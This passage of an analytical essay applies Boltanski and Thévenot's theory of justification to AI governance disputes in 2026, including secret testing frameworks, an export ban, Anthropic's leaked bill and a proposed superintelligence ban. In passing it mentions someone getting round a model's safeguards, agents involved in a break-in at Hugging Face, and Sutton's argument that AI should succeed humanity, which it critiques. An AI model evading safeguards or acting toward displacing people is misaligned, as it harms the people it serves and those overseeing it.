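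Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. This reading is persuasive for the summer of 2026, when two leading developers changed their releases as the government wished. It is less certain that the scheme amounts to a lasting licensing system, because a licence normally comes with published conditions and a right of appeal, and outsiders cannot tell whether this scheme has either.

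The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner lists what remained unknown in October, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that officials were still withholding it ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

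Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, since developers could train for questions they had seen, but that doesn't explain why officials won't say which models the framework covers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June ban as arbitrary. The ban followed a report, apparently from Amazon, that someone had got round the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test with agreed thresholds. Transformer could not tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

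Transformer's complaint was that Washington had built the worst version of licensing, so a better statute could answer it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects licensing altogether. It argues that whoever governs next will use any choke point as a political tool, and that developers can simply share new models with the government's existing AI testing centre a few weeks before release. The June ban is good evidence for the institute's fear, but it is also evidence that officials can create a choke point without a licensing law. If so, the lack of a statute protects companies less than the institute assumes.

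### A draft to bargain over and a bill to ban

On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" that outside evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

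Each part can be read as a concession to a different standard. Evaluation provides industrial evidence, the court provides a civic check on officials, and a single national rule spares companies from having to comply with several state ones. The requirement to go to court would also have made the June ban much harder to impose, which matters to a company that had just been subject to it.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their objection to the court clause is strong because evidence about the most capable models is usually ambiguous. Anthropic has struggled to show whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, and a government lawyer with less access would find it even harder to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The clause overriding state laws could also undo compromises reached in California and New York. Anthropic called this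 wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose to ban superintelligence instead. All the other texts rest on a trade with developers, but this bill neither offers them lighter duties in return for disclosure nor sets a level of risk at which they may proceed. Supporters of a ban can use Olle Häggström's objection that the people at risk have not consented. Opponents can reply, as Joni Ernst did about a pause, that China would continue development.

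Supporters of a ban on superintelligence refuse to compromise on the goal, but the ban would still need something officials can measure. Nobody can observe superintelligence before it exists, so officials would have to forbid something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that design their successors. They would then face the same problem as California, which chose a number that most of Anthropic's new models now fall below. The ban's supporters can answer that they would rather set the line too low and stop some harmless models. Developers would bear the burden of that error, whereas under SB 53 the public bears the burden of a line that is too high.

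By early December 2026 neither proposal had become law. Anthropic still had to produce its revised wording, and the state laws that its draft might override remained in force or were due to take effect.

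## Rivalry, emergency and power, and what the theory leaves out

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence say that China would build it anyway. Senators made the same point at the hearing on rogue AI, and developers rely on a similar argument when their safety frameworks let them do less on safety if a competitor does. This argument is hard to place in any of Boltanski and Thévenot's orders of worth. Unlike a price or a failure rate, which can be used to rank anybody, "our side must win" ranks people by the country they come from, which breaches the theory's requirement of common humanity.

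Appeals to emergency and secrecy cause similar trouble. People who declare an emergency ask others to stop arguing, and people who invoke secrecy withhold the test that could settle the argument. Where no scholar is named, the judgment about whether such claims fit the theory is this report's interpretation, not a published finding.

### Rivalry between countries

To apply Boltanski and Thévenot's test of the newcomer, suppose a Chinese engineer joins the Senate hearing. She has no reason to accept that Americans should lead because they are Americans. But she could debate the claim that everybody, including Chinese citizens, would be freer if democracies built the most powerful systems first. That is a civic claim, and she might reply that nobody outside the United States elected its government to decide for them.

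Joni Ernst's remark that China would not pause is a prediction, so it needs no order of worth. It doesn't rank anyone, and evidence about Chinese laboratories could prove it wrong. Much of the talk about a race consists of similar predictions or claims about what is good for everyone. The theory excludes only the view that one country's advantage is good in itself.

*Orders of worth and the moral conceptions of health in global politics* (Hanrieder, 2016) applies the theory to international relations, where scholars often explain identity by contrasting a self with an other. Hanrieder treats orders of worth as moral stories about humankind as a whole that link people to a higher common good. She reconstructs four from scholarly writings and the policies of global health institutions, and calls them survival, fairness, production and spirit. In the order of survival, people speak as members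 of a species.

The 22-word statement on extinction, which listed AI alongside pandemics, fits this order better than it fits any of Boltanski and Thévenot's six. Unlike a boast about national advantage, a warning about extinction passes the test because everyone belongs to the human species.

Appeals to survival can still clash with appeals to fairness. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus from the World Health Organization, objecting that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Judged by survival, Indonesia was hoarding something everybody needed, but fairness supported its refusal to supply a product for richer countries. A country that hid its AI incidents would look selfish in the same way, but it could also complain of unfairness if export controls kept it from buying the best chips.

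National security is harder to treat as a justification than survival, because it protects some people against others. The best evidence that it can be treated as one is that governments justify it in front of the foreigners it is meant to guard against. Niemann uses Boltanski's sociology to study the United Nations Security Council and proposes coding its texts for principles of worth related to the Council's responsibility. Lesch's *Praxistheorien und Normenforschung in den Internationalen Beziehungen* presents the same sociology as one of three approaches that could enrich research on international norms. *Four moral models of global health security* (Butcher, Kingori and Parker, 2026) draws on interviews and treats security as a moral matter with more than one meaning.

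The theory also allows for new orders. *Socialism Order of Worth and Analytical Adequacy Axiom* proposes one based on collective welfare, with solidarity as its higher principle. It derives this order from Pierre Rosanvallon's political philosophy, much as Boltanski and Thévenot derived civic worth from Rousseau.

A security order would meet several of the theory's conditions. Soldiers would rank high because they risk their lives for people who do not, which is the kind of sacrifice the theory requires. An attack would test whether the protection works. To satisfy common humanity as well, the principle would have to allow every country to protect its own people, which a speaker can defend to a foreigner.

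However, an American who makes this argument grants that China may race for the same reason. Two countries with equally good reasons to race also have a reason to agree on limits, so in this form the argument supports negotiation at least as well as it supports racing. Anyone who wants it to support only racing has to add that one country deserves to win, and has to justify that with another order, usually the civic one.

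National advantage fits poorly with Boltanski and Thévenot's list partly because they passed over philosophies of power and force when they chose which philosophers to draw on. The poor fit is therefore weak evidence that appeals to national advantage are illegitimate, but it helps explain why a senator such as Rick Scott speaks of a threatened way of life as well as an advantage.

### Emergency and secrecy

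People who declare an emergency need not dispute anybody's standard, because they can say there is no time to apply it. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a sense of crisis and talk of a threat to humanity, after companies released powerful generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. This finding about the alarm's effect on policy holds whether or not the alarm was justified. Campaigners for a pause and people who want to beat China both say that time is short, but they draw opposite conclusions.

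Others can test an emergency claim, but not at the moment somebody makes it. They can agree beforehand on what will count as an emergency and what must then happen, as California did with its deadlines for incident reports, and they can examine afterwards whether the danger was real.

The Commerce Department suddenly banned exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without having published a threshold for such a step, and officials later withheld the framework for testing new models. Boltanski and Thévenot's theory can accommodate officials who welcome a later inquiry, since they are asking to postpone the test, but officials who refuse any inquiry are relying on power or on trust.

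People who invoke secrecy are also making a domestic appeal, because they are asking those who cannot see the evidence to trust those who can. How much trust this requires depends on what is secret. If test questions are hidden, or material is redacted as in METR's study of Anthropic, outsiders can still check something. If the criteria are secret too, outsiders cannot tell a test from a decision that officials would have made anyway.

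A company can keep information secret and still justify the secrecy publicly. For example, it can say that publishing the details of an attack would help criminals. Avoiding embarrassment is a reason that only its shareholders would accept.

### Successors to humanity

Some technologists think that AI systems could rightly replace human beings. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for this succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He added that people could choose to see such systems as their offspring and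 be proud of them.

The claim that succession will happen is a prediction, and a person could believe it and be horrified. The comparison with offspring is used to justify succession, and this justification is domestic, since good parents make way for their children. But parents give up only their own place, while Sutton's successors would also displace people who never agreed to have them. Olle Häggström's objection about the taxi driver and his passengers applies here too.

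A view that ranks machines above humans because of what they are has the same defect as Alexis Carrel's eugenic city, since no human can ever rise. A defender could reply that rank should depend on ability, with humans and machines starting as equals. But the theory also requires those of high rank to be of use to those of low rank, which is impossible if humans no longer exist. A world in which AI systems ran most things and humans flourished might still satisfy the theory.

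Whether machines belong in the community is a separate question. Lafaye and Thévenot's river could not take part in a dispute about its own worth, whereas a language model can at least produce arguments. If standing comes from the ability to argue, AI systems have a better claim than rivers, but if it comes from having a life that can go well or badly, their claim depends on facts about machine experience that nobody has established. Boltanski and Thévenot did not have to choose between these criteria because they assumed that members of the community were human.

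The theory does not refute the view that common humanity is a prejudice in favour of one species, because it bases the constraint of common humanity on the justifications that people accept. It does predict that believers in succession will have great trouble persuading the people who would be replaced.

### Whether power decides

The Frankfurt School philosopher Axel Honneth objects that Boltanski and Thévenot neglect lasting social structure. If each situation determines which standard applies, the theory explains little about how laws, property and the division of labour shaped the situation beforehand. OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers illustrates the problem. Both sides gave reasons, but only OpenAI could end the other side's employment, and it could do so without winning the argument.

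Jensen quotes another charge from Honneth's review of *On Justification*, that Boltanski and Thévenot think people "always and everywhere" presuppose an order that rewards achievement with status. Jensen calls this misplaced because the book belongs to a broader research programme in which justification is one aspect of life. Boltanski and Thévenot do say that people mostly get by without justifying themselves, so Jensen is right to reject the charge. But the complaint about structure is still valid, because a theory of one aspect of life can misdescribe that aspect if it ignores who owns the place where people are arguing.

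Each approach may also be incomplete without the other. Basaure's *In the epicenter of politics* (2016) argues that Honneth's tradition has left the political sociology of these struggles relatively unexplored, and draws on Boltanski and Thévenot to address this. Honneth's theory could explain why people feel wronged, and Boltanski and Thévenot's could explain how they turn that feeling into a complaint that others have to answer.

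Critical sociologists in Bourdieu's tradition go further and hold that power decides disputes and justifications only make the outcome look better. Susen (2014), in *Luc Boltanski and His Critics*, summarises Bridget Fowler's account of Boltanski's career, which starts with work he wrote with Bourdieu in the 1970s. In one study they argued that a Parisian accent gives its speakers advantages because French society treats it as the legitimate way to talk. Boltanski later objected that Bourdieu treated sociologists as able to see through domination and everyone else as merely living under it.

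Fowler thinks that Boltanski's work of the early 1990s was relativist, since it makes every justification depend on a setting, and that his later books avoided this. Jensen denies that the earlier theory was relativist, because it holds that ordinary people can distinguish what is from what ought to be. This answers the charge that the theory reduces morality to custom, but it does not settle which order should prevail when two conflict, and Boltanski and Thévenot never claimed to know.

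Susen holds that justification always involves interests and power, because people bring unequal resources to it. This is more plausible than the view that the reasons people give have no effect. If they had none, OpenAI would not have needed to deny that the dismissals were about safety. Because it did deny this, a document that suggests otherwise could seriously embarrass the company. An employer who gave no reasons would not face that constraint.

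Another objection is that sociologists who only describe other people's criticism lose the ability to criticise. *Revisiting Critique* (Asdal and Doganova, 2025) sets out Boltanski's 1990 reply. He argued that people already use sociologists' writing in their own disputes, so sociologists lose the distance that Bourdieu relied on. A critic steps outside a situation by bringing in an order of worth that nobody there had invoked. The sociologist's task is to collect every side's statements, set them against one another and make their grounds explicit.

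Häggström did something like this when he introduced consent into a calculation of lives and growth. Michel Callon, a sociologist of science, gave a different reply in 1999. He thought sociologists should work alongside the people they study and carry what those people learn elsewhere, as he did with patients' organisations for rare diseases.

Asdal and Doganova worry that sociologists may be least likely to work with the least powerful people, because those people lack the resources to run the experiments that sociologists like to study. The same worry applies to AI disputes, because open letters, hearings and company policies record the reasoning of people who can get a text published or an invitation to testify.

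### Criticism that strengthens its target

Boltanski took up the problem of domination in *On Critique* (2011; French original 2009), where he distinguished "reality" from the "world". Reality is the order that institutions maintain with their categories, qualifications and tests. The world is everything that happens, which always includes more than those categories capture. A critic can accept the categories and show, for example, that an examination favours the children of the rich, or can point to experiences that the categories miss and call the categories arbitrary.

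He also described two ways for powerful people to deal with critics. In simple domination they defend the existing tests and correct the faults that critics expose. In complex or managerial domination they keep changing the tests, so critics end up attacking tests that have already been replaced. Susen (2012) finds five faults in the book, including vagueness about institutions, a narrow idea of emancipation and too little attention to the many centres of power in a complex society. Power over AI has several centres. The Commerce Department could force Anthropic to withdraw its models, and Anthropic could redact METR's evidence.

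Sociologists have used Boltanski's distinction to explain what happens to complaints about biased algorithms. Critics show, for example, that a lending system refuses women more often than men. Engineers respond with a measure of fairness such as equal opportunity, which requires that

$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay, woman}) = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay, man})$$

Suppose 100 women and 100 men would repay a loan, and the lender approves 60 of the women and 80 of the men. It can meet the condition by approving 20 more of the women. If it picks the 20 richest women it had refused, the approval rates become equal but the poorer women are no better off.

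When critics object that the categories are too crude, lenders can collect more data. One study found that phone and location records made lending fairer to applicants with low incomes and little education. But, as in the continuous tests that Cardon and John-Mathews describe, a refused applicant no longer has a visible rule to challenge, so the lender becomes harder to criticize. The sociologists propose keeping a stable test, in categories that people understand, alongside the algorithm.

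Asdal and Doganova recall Boltanski and Chiapello's larger thesis that capitalism renews itself by absorbing the criticism aimed at it. AI safety may be a parallel case. Companies took up the demand for caution and made it a reason to work for them, and Anthropic's shifting threshold for automated research resembles a test that keeps changing. Critics don't always lose when companies absorb their criticism, since the filters against biological weapons exist and protect people. Absorption becomes domination when nobody outside the company can say in advance what would count as failure.

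### Disputes that stay cold, narrow or angry

Boltanski and Thévenot's theory starts when somebody speaks up, so it has least to offer where nobody does. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) asked why Canadian news conveyed so little of the controversy over AI found in research and policy debates. They used software to sort the coverage of five major newspapers by topic, and interviewed French- and English-speaking journalists. They found that journalists' routines for dealing with experts, entrepreneurs and governments cool disputes and promote the country's AI industry. Canada's press may be unusually friendly to AI, because the country has advertised itself as a leader in the field since a team of its academics won a prominent image-recognition contest in 2012.

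The disputes that do break out tend to involve specialists. Shaping AI, a research project led in Britain by the sociologist Noortje Marres, studied five controversies from 2012 to 2022 by consulting experts, analysing Twitter and interviewing people. Its *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports that people with direct knowledge of AI research or its effects dominated most of the Twitter debates, while policymakers and the professions were less prominent. About 35 British experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts then assessed the controversies at a workshop. All five controversies involved concern about the power of technology companies.

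One case concerned COMPAS, a system that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists accused it of racial bias. The workshop noted that a technician could treat the bias as a minor fault and fix it with a better-fitted model or more data. Others saw it as one sign of structural inequality in a country with a very large prison population. Improving the model would satisfy a critic who accepts the system's categories, but it would not address the complaint about prisons.

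In another case, Britain's National Health Service shared patients' records with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Standards for sharing data already existed, and the regulator ruled that the health service, not DeepMind, had broken the rules. The ruling did not settle whether private companies should profit from public data, which was the larger grievance.

*A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider consultation, covering Britain, France, Germany and Canada between 2021 and 2023. Some of the controversies that experts named were "frictions", in which a particular system, such as image recognition or a recommendation algorithm, caused demonstrable problems in a particular place. Others concerned generative AI such as ChatGPT and covered many topics superficially. Poletti and colleagues describe a shift from "deep" to "wide" controversies. They think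 deep controversies are better suited to democratic control because organised communities have specific stakes in them, whereas wide ones involve a general public with no obvious representative.

This finding shows a limit of Boltanski and Thévenot's theory, in which people settle disputes with objects. A friction provides such objects, such as a camera in a school or a score in a court file, but a dispute about AI in general provides few. The break-in at Hugging Face may have changed this for arguments about loss of control, since it left investigators a record of what the agents did.

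The consultation is also limited because it asked experts. Its organisers defined experts broadly, as anyone with experience of the issue and a commitment to genuine debate, but people who had never thought of themselves as taking part in an AI controversy were unlikely to answer. Marres and three colleagues edited a special issue on this problem. According to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), they argue that controversies may limit people's chances to participate as well as widen them. If people take a dispute seriously only once specialists disagree, the dispute confirms the specialists' authority whichever side wins.

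*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* studies debate outside expert circles. It analyses 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 news videos that the French broadcaster TF1 posted on YouTube between March 2022 and May 2024, comparing comments about AI with those about electric vehicles, nuclear technology and climate change. The counts showed little sign that a distinct public had formed around AI, and a closer reading found mostly hostility towards elites and institutions. The paper explains this with the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea that people with unrelated grievances unite against a common adversary. AI becomes a symbol of institutional power, and commenters say little about the technology itself.

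People who comment on one broadcaster's videos are a poor sample of the French public, and the format encourages short insults more than reasoned complaints. Some hostile comments may also imply a justification. "They only look after themselves" accuses officials of serving private interests instead of the general interest, which is a standard civic criticism. But setting the people against the elite divides humanity into sides, just as setting countries against each other does. Where commenters want the elite beaten and would accept no reform from it, the dispute is not one that an order of worth could settle.

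Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) find in *Creating certainty where there is none* that influential technology commentators also use the concept of AI to mobilise people, so the practice is not limited to angry people.

### Interests compared with justifications

A simpler theory is that people support whatever benefits them and find reasons afterwards. It explains some AI disputes at least as well as Boltanski and Thévenot's theory does. OpenAI's changing interests could explain why Sam Altman's position on licensing changed, and cost could explain what happened to the clauses in Anthropic's safety policy. At the United Nations, the American veto made the refusal decisive, whatever the reasons for refusing.

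Interests explain much less about who joins whom. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had no obvious common stake in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the variety of standards in it better explains how both could sign. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic without any shares went against his financial interest. An account that finds a new interest for every case, such as a desire for fame in his, cannot be proved wrong. Boltanski and Thévenot's theory also explains why the loss of the shares mattered to his audience, because it removed one reason to doubt his word.

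The two accounts explain different parts of OpenAI's dispute with its researchers. Power explains how the company could dismiss them, and its commercial interests may explain why it did, though the public evidence doesn't settle that. Neither explains why each side could go on believing it had answered the other. That was possible because OpenAI was talking about trust, while Tomek Korbak was talking about his job.

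Neither theory explains much when a person never learns that there is something to dispute. If an algorithm refuses a borrower a loan because of her phone records, she has an interest in the outcome and could probably justify a complaint, but she may think she simply did not qualify.
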